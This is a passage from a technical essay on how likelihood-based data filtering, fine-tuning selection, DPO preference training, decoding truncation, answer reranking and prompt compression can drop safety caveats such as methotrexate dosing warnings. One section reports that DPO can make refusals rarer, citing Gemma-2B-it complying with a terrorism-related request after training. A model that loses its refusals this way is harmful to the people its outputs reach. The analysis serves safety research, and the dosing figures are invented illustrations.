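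Large models tolerated large amounts of junk text in their training data. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the raw sample. A 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough on the mixture reached a lower loss (average surprisal on test text) than one trained on the raw sample alone, even when there was several times more scrambled text than raw text. They suggest that the model still learned which words belong together. But scrambling "do not take methotrexate every day" destroys the instruction, so a lower loss doesn't mean that a model has learned what its training data prohibits.

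Their argument also does not cover false statements. They expect a model to learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if it reads the sentence often enough, and a wrong dose is the same kind of error. To check how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 pages supporting the correct answer and 0.23 contradicting it. This balance is reassuring, but a language model made the judgements and the check covered only four subjects.

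Most developers can't spend 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important for anyone short of compute. Nait Saada and colleagues studied that situation. Their models, with 350 million parameters, always had enough filtered text to train on without repeating any. They filtered with a classifier. Ideally, its score $s$ for a document depends only on a ratio $r$:

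$$r = \frac{P_{\text{trusted}}}{P_{\text{web}}}, \qquad s = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

Here $P_{\text{trusted}}$ is the document's probability in a trusted, high-quality collection, and $P_{\text{web}}$ is its probability in the web crawl. The score rises with the ratio $P_{\text{trusted}}/P_{\text{web}}$, so a page that is rare on the web can score well if it is less rare in the trusted collection, whereas a low perplexity requires the text to be common.

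Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with two of the trusted collections, the strictest filters left models worse at predicting the trusted text than no filtering did. To explain this, Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted collection into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, the models improved on the part least like the web and got much worse on the part most like it. The researchers regard the web-like part as lower in quality, and the benchmark accuracy supports this view. However, a trusted leaflet written in everyday language would probably fall in that part.

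The two studies are compatible. Filtering helps when compute is scarce and text is plentiful, but it stops helping when there is enough compute to train a large model on all the text repeatedly. All of these studies evaluate filters by loss and benchmark scores. None of them measures how many warnings or doses remain after filtering, or tests whether the resulting models give them correctly.

### Choosing answers for fine-tuning

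Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and the developer often chooses between several answers to the same question. Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate worked solutions written by larger models, the teachers. One selection rule scores each candidate solution by its average log-probability under the student and picks the highest, on the theory that the student learns best from text it is already likely to produce.

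Just, Ko and Jia (2025) tested this rule on maths solutions in *The Signal Is in the Steps*. The rule worked when all the solutions came from one teacher. They divided answers from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, into three groups by score and trained a student on each. The student's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.0% with the lowest-scoring group and to 34.9% with the middle group, and rose to 38.2% with the highest.

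The ranking reversed across teachers. Of three teachers, Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions with the highest average scores, but students trained on them were the least accurate. Students trained on QwQ-32B's lower-scoring solutions were the most accurate. All the solutions reached the right answer, so correctness can't explain the difference.

Just and colleagues blame verbosity and repetition. In one solution, the student model gave the last digit of "177" a probability of 16% when the number first appeared, 90.4% when the solution checked it and 99.99% in the final answer. Mistakes also become more probable when repeated. In the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the first "3" had a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%. Similarly, an answer that states a wrong dose three times could get a higher average likelihood than one that states it once.

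Their alternative scores each step of a solution separately, with only the question and the few preceding steps as context, and then averages over the steps:

$$\text{local score} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_i|} \log P(s_i^t \mid x,\ s_{i-k}, \dots, s_{i-1},\ s_i^{<t})$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_p$ are the steps, $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in step $i$, and $k$ is the number of earlier steps in the student's context. Long steps no longer outweigh short ones, and repeating something from much earlier raises the score less. The local score ranked the three teachers correctly when the context was short, but the wrong ranking returned when the context covered half or more of the earlier steps.

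The researchers then pooled the solutions and picked one for each of 817 problems.

| Selection rule | Accuracy, 7-billion-parameter student | Accuracy, 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Highest global average | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Highest local score | 44.0% | 72.6% |

For the larger student model, selecting by the global average worked worse than selecting at random. The local score also beat the global average on science questions (by 9.1 points) and hard programming problems (by 2.9 points).

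Just and colleagues added up the token probabilities in 500 long solutions to show what influences each score. Filler such as "Okay" and "So" made up 42.3% of the total under the global score and 18.7% under the local one, while mathematical symbols made up 31.2% and 48.6%. These percentages are an imperfect measure of what decides the ranking, because the scores average the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives improbable tokens a larger effect than probable ones.

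Local scoring can penalise a caveat more than global averaging does. In the earlier methotrexate answer, two sentences average -0.5 per token and the caveat averages -2.0. If each sentence counts as a step, both scores are -0.5 without the caveat. Adding it lowers the global average to -0.8 and the local score to -1.0, assuming the shorter context leaves the probabilities unchanged. The local score falls further because the caveat counts as a third of the answer. Just and colleagues tested local scoring only on maths, science and code, where an improbable step may be a good sign that something is missing from the reasoning, whereas in medical advice it may be the warning the patient needs.

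They also mention that the local score can't check consistency over long distances, so later steps that follow correctly from an early error can still score well. If the first step gets a patient's weight wrong, every dose calculated from it may get a high score.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A developer deciding which documents to discard would ideally know which ones the model relies on to give a correct dose. Data attribution methods try to identify those documents. Many compare two gradients, the change in the model's weights that training on a document would cause and the change that would make a given answer more likely. The more similar the two are, the higher the document's score.

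Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that these methods also suffer from dilution, because they average over all the tokens in a document when only a few of them state the fact. The usual training loss makes this worse. It gives a token with probability $p$ a gradient proportional to $1-p$, so a token the model has learned to predict almost perfectly has almost no effect on the score. They replaced that loss with the negative log-odds:

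$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

The gradient points in the same direction but no longer shrinks as the model becomes certain. At $p = 0.99$ it is 100 times larger than before. If a model has learned a dose well, the token for that dose regains its influence. Only the highest-scoring tokens in each document were then averaged.

To know which documents had taught the model each fact, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, which it could have learned only from their documents. One test had 50 documents for each of 50 facts, along with decoys that resembled the questions. The simplest gradient method found 1% of the relevant documents. Counting only each document's top ten tokens raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it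 to 100%. The combination raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the invented datasets.

On an outside benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost on the tested facts. A bigger loss means that the method found documents that mattered. For a method called TRAK, using log-odds increased the loss from 8% to 40%. Restricting the score to the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, at most six points in either direction. The benefit of this restriction may therefore depend on how concentrated the evidence is within a document.

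A dose resembles the facts in these tests because it can be stated in a few tokens. But the experiments covered only one-token answers, and the invented facts came from fine-tuning on a single task. Simple keyword matching also did well on the invented facts, so searching the corpus for a rare drug name may work nearly as well.

### Training towards refusals can make them rarer

Likelihood can also go wrong as a training target. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

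$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Both answers can become less likely, and the loss still improves as long as the rejected one falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

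Suppose that a model faces a dangerous request and that both answers in the pair are refusals, one more polite than the other. With invented numbers, training might do this:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rejected refusal | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Complying with the request | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Training raised the preferred refusal from 1.3 to 10 times as likely as the rejected one, which is a success by DPO's measure. But the probability that the model refuses at all fell from 70% to 11%.

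*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case that Razin and colleagues reported in 2024. They asked Gemma-2B-it, a small Google chatbot, for steps a terrorist organisation could take to infiltrate a government agency. The model refused at first, but after DPO it could comply because training had moved probability away from refusals.

Their explanation is that when the model represents the two answers in a pair too similarly, lowering the likelihood of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. They measured this similarity with the CHES score, which compares the model's internal representations of the two answers, and removed the most similar pairs from the training data. This could work better than the usual precaution of also training the model to imitate good answers.

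Later papers propose other causes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained on single pairs and on many pairs together, using 64 prompts. With a single pair, one training step made the preferred answer more likely, as intended. With many, the updates from one pair also affected related answers in others, which could lower the probability of a preferred answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO not accounting for all the answers outside the pair, and adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability constant. In the example above, that would have kept the two refusals' combined probability from falling from 0.70 to 0.11. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the method measures distance from the original model, and *Stable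 Preference Optimization* (2025) splits the training into two nested optimisation problems. These explanations may well overlap, since similar answers are also most likely to interfere with each other.

Developers should track the probability of the refusals themselves during training, because the gap between preferred and rejected answers can keep widening while the model becomes less likely to refuse.

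### Keeping rare material in the data

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each domain. CCNet did this for languages because their perplexity distributions differed, probably because the Wikipedias used to train the reference models differed in size. Separate thresholds could also work for subjects. Suppose a single threshold keeps half of a crawl but only a tenth of its drug leaflets. Setting the threshold at each subject's median would keep half of the leaflets too, but it would still discard the half with the most unusual wording, which may include the most specific warnings.

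Seo and colleagues took a similar approach but changed the reference instead of the threshold. They recalculated token frequencies on an equal mix of the original corpus and program code, which made code look less unusual. The model's score on symbolic tasks rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and its average from 9.20 to 9.48, but its language understanding score fell from 10.31 to 8.97. The change added ten minutes of processing. Mixing in drug labels might make doses look less unusual too, but nobody in these studies tried it.

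A second option is to replace the hard cut-off with sampling, so that low-scoring documents are less likely to be kept but are not ruled out. If 1,000 pages contain an unusual warning and all of them score below the threshold, a hard cut-off removes them all, while keeping each with a probability of 5% leaves about 50. Nait Saada and colleagues note that OpenAI used a form of random sampling with its classifier for GPT-3. They also tested importance sampling, which draws documents so that the result matches a trusted collection as a whole. Models trained this way predicted the trusted text better than models trained on classifier-filtered data, but did not show the same gains on benchmarks. A developer who cares about everything in a set of drug labels might still prefer importance sampling.

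Sampling still loses most rare pages, so a quota is safer for the most important material. The developer decides which classes of document to protect, such as dosing instructions, contraindications or refusals, and keeps a fixed amount of each regardless of the filter's score. The best evidence for this comes from fine-tuning. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3, an open model from Meta, on harmless medical questions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 4.4% to 15.3%. They cite earlier experiments in which adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data prevented this kind of decline in safety. But refusals aren't the only thing that matters, because the unsafe share was only 4.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote the medical answers as itemised lists without adding any refusals.

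A quota also depends on recognising the protected material. A simple pattern can find a number followed by "mg", but caveats come in so many wordings that a search will miss some. The developer would need to check how many of each kind remain after filtering.

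## Generating and choosing outputs by likelihood

A model that has learned a warning in training may still leave it out of an answer. The decoding rule that turns the model's probabilities into text may exclude unlikely tokens, including those in the warning. Many systems also generate several answers and keep only one, which may lack the warning even if others include it.

### How decoding rules pick the next token

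Suppose a model has written "Take 15 mg of methotrexate once a week". In this invented example, the next token is a full stop with probability 0.62, "and" with 0.20, a comma with 0.09 and "unless" with 0.05. The word "unless" would begin "unless you have liver disease". Forty other tokens, most of them poor choices, have a probability of 0.001 each.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it ends the sentence. Beam search extends several partial answers one token at a time and, at each step, keeps a fixed number with the highest total log-probability. Starting from this one partial answer, a beam of two would keep the continuations with the full stop and with "and". It would drop "unless" before computing how probable the rest of that caveat is.

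Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts them first:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, and sampling turns into greedy decoding as the temperature approaches 0. In the example, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the chance of "unless" from 5% to 2%. A temperature of 1.5 raises it to 7.5%, but it also raises the combined chance of the forty poor choices from 4% to 22%.

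Truncation rules exclude some tokens before sampling and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The table shows how the main rules affect the example at a temperature of 1.

| Rule | What it allows | Tokens allowed here | Chance of "unless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | The k most probable tokens | 10 | 5.2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | The most probable tokens, until their total reaches p | 3 | 0 |
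| Top-p, p = 0.95 | As above | 4 | 5.2% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Tokens at least 0.1 times as probable as the top one | 3 | 0 |
| Epsilon floor, 0.0009 | Tokens with a probability above the floor | 44 | 5.0% |

Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the first three tokens, ending with the comma, because their probabilities add up to 0.91. Min-p at 0.1 excludes "unless" because its probability is just below the threshold of 0.062, a tenth of the full stop's. Both settings are ordinary, and Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) chose them for the comparisons in *Min-k Sampling* based on earlier studies and guidelines. Eta sampling is a variant of the epsilon floor that lowers the floor when the model's probabilities are spread widely across tokens, but it would allow the same tokens in this example.

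If "unless" is excluded, the model can still give the caveat. It could write "but not if you have liver disease" after the comma, or put the warning in a separate sentence. But the caveat's probability is split between these wordings, so each may fall below the cut-off.

A token that the rule allows may still rarely appear. At 5% a draw, the chance that at least one of 20 answers contains "unless" at this point is

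$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

At a temperature of 0.7 it is only 35%. Someone who sees a single answer has a 5% chance of getting this caveat, and a program that ranks the 20 answers by likelihood may still reject the one that has it.

### How much human wording truncation forbids

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measures how often these rules forbid words that people use. The researchers ran five open models, from GPT2-XL to Falcon2-11B, over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. At each position, they checked whether the rule would have allowed the token that the writer chose. They mainly wanted to explain why machine-written text is easy to detect.

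Among common sampling settings, top-k excluded 18.1% of the writers' tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50, and top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.0%. Greedy decoding would have chosen a different token from the writer's about half the time. With top-k at 10, the excluded share was highest for Wikipedia (20.4%) and lowest for news (15.7%), possibly because encyclopaedia articles use more specialised words.

A second analysis on the same texts added probability floors, with slightly different results for the older rules.

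| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon floor, 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Epsilon floor, 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |

The lower epsilon floor excluded fewer than half as many human-written tokens as top-p at 0.9, while allowing about the same number of tokens on average. The methotrexate example suggests that this is because top-p can exclude a token with a 5% chance when a few others are very likely, whereas an epsilon floor excludes only tokens whose own probability is below the floor.

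The exclusion rates also closely matched the probability that each rule removed. Top-p at 0.9 removed 8% of the models' probability on average and 8.8% of the writers' tokens. So without truncation, the models would, on the whole, have picked tokens from the tail about as often as people did.

Garcés Arias and colleagues tagged the parts of speech in 600 passages to find out which words top-k sampling excluded. They ran this analysis with only three GPT-2 models. At k = 10, top-k excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and 12.0% of those in function words. At k = 50, it excluded 24.4% and 2.7%, respectively.

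The finer categories are more useful for safety-critical content. The rule at k = 10 excluded 47.7% of numerals and 54.5% of adverbs, which include "possibly" and "never". It excluded 26.0% of subordinating conjunctions, such as "unless" and "if", but only 6.7% of particles, which include "not". Doses therefore seem far more likely to be excluded than plain negations. But most numerals in these genres are probably years, scores and the like, and a dose already in the prompt would be much easier to predict.

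These rates may not apply to current chatbots. Within the GPT-2 family, they fell as the models got larger, from 40.5% to 32.5% for content words in news. Later training probably raises them. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, note that such training often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so only a few remain after truncation at each step.

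The study included no medical text and did not look at warnings. It also counted every excluded token equally, so losing "begin" when "start" is available counted as much as losing the correct dose. It tested whether detectors would catch text generated with probability floors, but did not assess the quality of that text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) goes further and states that the correct token for a rare fact often lies in the part of the distribution that top-k and top-p remove, but it does not measure how often this happens.

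### Why decoders cut the tail

Truncation exists because many improbable tokens are mistakes. In the methotrexate example, the forty poor choices together have only a 4% chance of being sampled. But if every step were like this one, a 40-token answer sampled without truncation would contain at least one poor choice 80% of the time.

Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, developed a way to measure this trade-off. They arranged sentences from English Wikipedia into a tree, which shows the words that people have used after a given beginning. They then found the smallest set of top-ranked tokens that covers all those words, $A^*$, and compared its size with that of the set a rule allows, $A$:

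$$\text{recall} = \min\left(\frac{|A|}{|A^*|},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{risk} = \max\left(\frac{|A|}{|A^*|} - 1,\, 0\right)$$

If covering the reasonable words takes 20 tokens, a rule that allows 10 has a recall of 0.5 and no risk, and one that allows 60 has full recall and a risk of 2. The number of tokens needed, which is the size of $A^*$, varied greatly between sentence beginnings, so a fixed k is bound to be too strict for some and too loose for others. The tree probably provides little information about drug names, because it was built without sentences containing words missing from a general word list that excludes proper names.

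The harm from a loose rule depends heavily on temperature. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, had models write stories for 100 prompts, and an automated judge compared each story with one sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. These are the win rates for Llama-2-7B, in per cent:

| Rule | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon floor | 62.18 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
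| Top-p | 62.07 | 4.39 | 0.00 |
| Min-p | 57.48 | 58.17 | 48.94 |
| p-less | 55.08 | 58.23 | 65.64 |

At a temperature of 1, the floor performed as well as top-p, so keeping more low-probability tokens did no visible harm. At higher temperatures, the performance of both collapsed. Raising the temperature before truncation lifts poor tokens above a fixed floor, and top-p must keep many of them to reach its total probability. In the methotrexate example at a temperature of 1.5, top-p at 0.9 keeps "unless" along with 22 of the 40 poor choices, while min-p at 0.1 keeps "unless" and none of the poor choices. Min-p therefore gives the caveat about a 10% chance of appearing.

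Rules that resist high temperatures can be the worst for a caveat. The p-less rule requires a token's probability to be at least the sum of all the squared probabilities:

$$p_i \ge \sum_j p_j^2$$

In the example at a temperature of 1, the sum is 0.435 and only the full stop passes. The min-k rule proposed by Ding and colleagues sorts the tokens and cuts the list at the largest drop in log-probability, after dividing each drop by its rank so that early drops count more. The drop after the full stop is 1.13. The drop from "unless" to the poor choices is 3.91, but it comes fourth, so it is divided by four and counts as 0.98. Min-k therefore also keeps only the full stop.

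Both rules did well in the tests in their papers. On maths problems at a temperature of 10, for instance, top-k, top-p and min-p fell to nearly zero accuracy, while min-k still solved some. But the tests scored maths, where an unlikely token is often an error, along with reasoning and creative writing. Neither study counted missing caveats.

Choosing likely tokens doesn't guarantee good text. In human ratings that Garcés Arias and colleagues reanalysed, beam search scored 2.00 out of 5, the lowest of the methods compared, while human writing scored 3.26. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1 with beam search made up a career in which an officer commanded the first, second, third and fourth battalions of the same regiment in successive years.

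### Temperature and the limits on scientific claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that a lower temperature reduced one kind of loss, in which a summary's conclusions are broader than those in the original. A lower temperature would be expected to lose more caveats, because it makes unlikely wording rarer. The study compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. A conclusion counted as broad if it made a claim about a whole category instead of the people studied, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

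One of the original texts reported that dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, omitting the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. Among summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the three Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the originals. For full medical articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval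 3.06 to 7.70). Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion to 1.9 times those for a plain request.

At a temperature of 0, the odds that a summary drew a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend this setting for high-stakes summaries. Only 400 of the summaries used it, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

This result is compatible with the methotrexate example if the original's careful wording was usually the most likely choice, which is plausible because the original was in the prompt. Suppose a model summarising a trial gives "was" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.4. At a temperature of 0.7 it will write "is" 36% of the time, and at 0 it never will. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely wording even more likely. The model is then more likely to keep a limit it would probably have copied anyway,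 but less likely to write an "unless" that has a 5% chance. The study did not record token probabilities, so this explanation is untested.

Its measure also doesn't directly track safety information, so the figures don't show how often a summary lost something a patient needed. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening a conclusion, but dropping the dose from a past-tense description of a result does not.

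### Ranking several answers by likelihood

Suppose a system samples 20 answers and only one contains the caveat "unless you have liver disease". All the answers share the 20 tokens before that point, which have an average log-probability of -0.5 nats. In the plain answers, a full stop comes next and adds -0.5, for a total of -10.5 and an average of -0.50 per token. In the answer with the caveat, "unless" adds -3.0 and the five tokens after it, including the full stop, add a combined -2.0, for a total of -15.0 and an average of -0.58. A ranker using either the total or the average therefore picks a plain answer.

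An answer's total log-probability can be little more than a measure of its length. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compared the two for answers from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model. Longer answers had lower total log-probabilities on every task, and on one task the correlation was close to -1.

A common compromise divides the total by a power of the length, $L^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the total and $\alpha = 1$ the average. *LBR* (2026) examined this correction in systems that recommend products by generating their titles. It could replace the bias towards short titles with a bias towards long ones. Recommendations were often most accurate with $\alpha$ close to 0, where much of the bias towards short titles remained.

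Ranking answers by average log-probability can favour long ones because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that, after the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens. Stock openings such as "To solve this problem" also scored highly. Ranking by this average can therefore place a long, formulaic answer above a short one with a specific warning.

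Ranking also depends on having different answers to choose from, and repeated sampling tends to produce the same likely text. Li and colleagues replaced sampling with a systematic search. Their method generates a greedy answer, returns to the most probable alternative it has not yet tried, and continues greedily from there. In the methotrexate example, it would be certain to try "unless" eventually, provided that the truncation rule allows the token and the budget is large enough to reach it.

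They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a model with half a billion parameters. With eight answers per problem and a majority vote, accuracy was 44.05%, compared with 40.94% for ordinary sampling with the same epsilon floor and 36.92% for beam search. But the vote counts only the final number, so if it were used to decide a dose, the caveats in the winning answers would not affect the result.

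### Choosing by consensus

Some systems rank answers with a reward model instead of likelihood. Another alternative, minimum Bayes risk selection, picks the answer that agrees best with the other samples. For a set of samples $R$ and a measure of agreement $u$, it chooses

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u(y, r)$$

Choosing the sample with the highest average similarity to the others avoids the preference for empty or very short text, because such text is unlike most of the other samples. It can still reject an answer with a rare caveat. For example, imagine 20 samples, of which only one includes the caveat. Any two plain answers have a similarity of 0.95, while a plain answer and the one with the caveat have a similarity of 0.80. Compared with the other 19 samples, each plain answer averages about 0.94 and the answer with the caveat averages 0.80, so a plain answer is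 chosen.

The outcome changes if $u$ measures how much of the other answer a candidate covers. The answer with the caveat contains everything in the 19 plain ones and scores 1. Each plain answer covers all but the one with the caveat and scores 0.95. But an invented side effect would raise the score just as much, so this measure needs a separate check that the additions are true.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combined consensus with a check against the source article. For each news article, they generated 16 candidate summaries and 64 further samples for comparison. Each candidate's score gave 75% weight to agreement with those samples and 25% to consistency with the article. The table shows results on one news dataset for two automatic measures of factual accuracy, where higher is better.

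| How the summary was chosen | FIZZ, compares with the article | MENLI entailment, compares with a human summary |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.36 | 4.46 |
| Consistency with the article only | 55.83 | 5.96 |
| Consensus only | 47.26 | 11.29 |
| Both | 52.44 | 10.44 |

Every form of reranking helped, but each did best on the measure most like its own scoring method. The consensus score used MENLI, and the consistency check worked on a principle similar to that of FIZZ. The gain also depended on the candidates. When a version of beam search generated them, the combined method lowered the FIZZ score from 68.44 to 65.85. Soetedjo and colleagues intended consensus to penalise information that the other samples lack. This penalty removes fabrications, but it applies equally to a true limitation that appears in only one of 16 summaries.

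Consensus has a different problem when the samples are of several kinds. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) built 3,000 sets of candidate replies that mixed, for example, questions with statements or lists with paragraphs. With two common similarity measures, the consensus choice was also the best representative of its own kind in only 36% and 48% of cases. In one example, a customer with a faulty router should have received either repair steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but the standard method chose a reply that mixed the two. If half of a chatbot's samples refused a dangerous request and half complied, the same tendency could favour an answer that partly complies.

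One remedy is to give more weight to agreement between answers of the same kind. On MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, this raised the win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points. It might not preserve a rare caveat, because in the router example the method chose from the largest group of answers, and those with the caveat would form a small group.

Consensus selection over ordinary text is also limited to returning one of the answers already sampled, as *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out. In the methotrexate example, 36% of batches of 20 answers contain no "unless" at that point. If none of the answers in such a batch gives the warning in other words either, no ranking method will recover it.

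## Shortening prompts and reasoning by predictability

A warning can also disappear before a model writes anything, if a program cuts it from the prompt. Prompts often contain whole documents, long chat histories and pages of instructions. Providers charge by the token and long prompts slow a model down, so developers shorten prompts with programs called compressors. Many compressors delete predictable words, so they are more likely to cut routine wording, such as an expected "not", than an unusual caveat.

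### Deleting what a model can guess

The approach goes back to Selective Context, a method that *Unlocking Context Constraints of LLMs* (2023) introduced. A small language model first calculates the surprisal of each token $x_t$, given the tokens before it. The program then groups the tokens into units, such as phrases or sentences, and adds up the surprisal within each unit $u$:

$$I(u) = \sum_{x_t \in u} -\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

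Finally, it deletes the units with the lowest totals until the text is short enough. A later version of the work, *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2023), found that phrases worked better as units than single tokens, and sentences worked worst. Halving the text reduced memory use by about 36% and made generation 1.32 times as fast. The researchers found no factual errors in a sample summary written from the shortened text, and suggest that models can infer much of what was deleted.

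LLMLingua, also from 2023, uses the same kind of score but splits the text into segments and compresses them one after another. According to Johnson, it shortened prompts by a factor of up to 20 while still performing reasonably well.

Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Do not take your methotrexate every day." With invented probabilities, the small model might score it like this:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
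|---|---|---|
| Do | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| not | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| take | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| your | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| methotrexate | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| every | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| day | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| full stop | 0.40 | 0.92 |

A compressor that deletes a quarter of the tokens in "Do not take your methotrexate every day." removes "not" and "your", leaving "Do take methotrexate every day." Deleting half the tokens also removes "day" and "methotrexate", leaving "Do take every." The lighter compression is more dangerous here because it produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

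A model given only "Do" could predict the missing "not", but the model that answers the question receives "Do take", with no sign that anything is missing.

Grouping words into phrases can help. If the program treats "Do not take" as one phrase, that phrase totals 2.86 nats, the highest in the sentence, so the program keeps "not". The lowest-scoring phrase is "your methotrexate", at 0.58 nats, and deleting it leaves "Do not take every day", which is still a prohibition. This works only if the program keeps the negation in the same phrase as its verb.

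### Numbers and function names

In *The Perplexity Paradox*, a small single-author study, Johnson argues that compressors also delete numbers. On this account, a model predicts that a number will follow "The farmer has", so the compressor treats the "15" in "The farmer has 15 apples" as redundant. It keeps Python keywords such as "def" because a model trained mostly on ordinary prose gives them low probability. In an analysis of 723 tokens, the average perplexity of numbers was 0.79 times that of ordinary content words.

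That difference could easily be chance. Average perplexity was 9,195 for 54 numbers and 11,697 for 105 content words, with standard deviations of 58,973 and 108,283, so the gap is about a fifth of its standard error. The figures also pool programming and maths prompts, although the claim is about maths. The averages don't show how many numbers a compressor would delete, because a few extreme values dominate them, whereas the tokens the compressor removed had an average perplexity of 2.03.

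The argument also has a gap, because predicting that a number comes next isn't the same as predicting that it is 15. A value becomes predictable when it belongs to a familiar expression or when the text has already stated it. Deleting a repeated value does no harm as long as the first mention remains.

The study's other main result concerns function signatures, the lines of code that give a function's name and inputs. When Johnson cut programming problems to 30–50% of their length, models solved 13 of 244 (5.3%). Most failures came from using a name that the program didn't define. Adding the signatures back after compression raised the number solved to 96 (39.3%).

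This fits badly with the claim that compressors keep code syntax, because the signatures should then have survived. The compressor may have kept "def" but dropped the function's name, since names had an average perplexity of 10,227, close to that of ordinary words, compared with 928,636 for keywords. The signatures may also have added information that some prompts never contained, because Johnson describes the problems in this benchmark as plain-language descriptions. The control group did unusually badly, solving 6.2% of problems at half length, compared with 23.3% in the paper's larger test. The experiment still suggests that copying one exact line into a shortened prompt can recover much of the lost performance, whatever caused the loss.

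### Learning which words matter

LLMLingua-2 (2024) replaces surprisal with a trained classifier. Zhou, Su and colleagues explain in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) that GPT-4 labelled tokens as important or unimportant and a smaller model learned to predict the labels. LLMLingua-2's developers objected that surprisal often undervalues tokens near the end of a sentence and uses only the words before a token, whereas their classifier reads the words on both sides. Whether the classifier keeps a "not" presumably depends on whether GPT-4 marked negations as important.

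Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, compared the two approaches on maths problems, with these accuracies in per cent:

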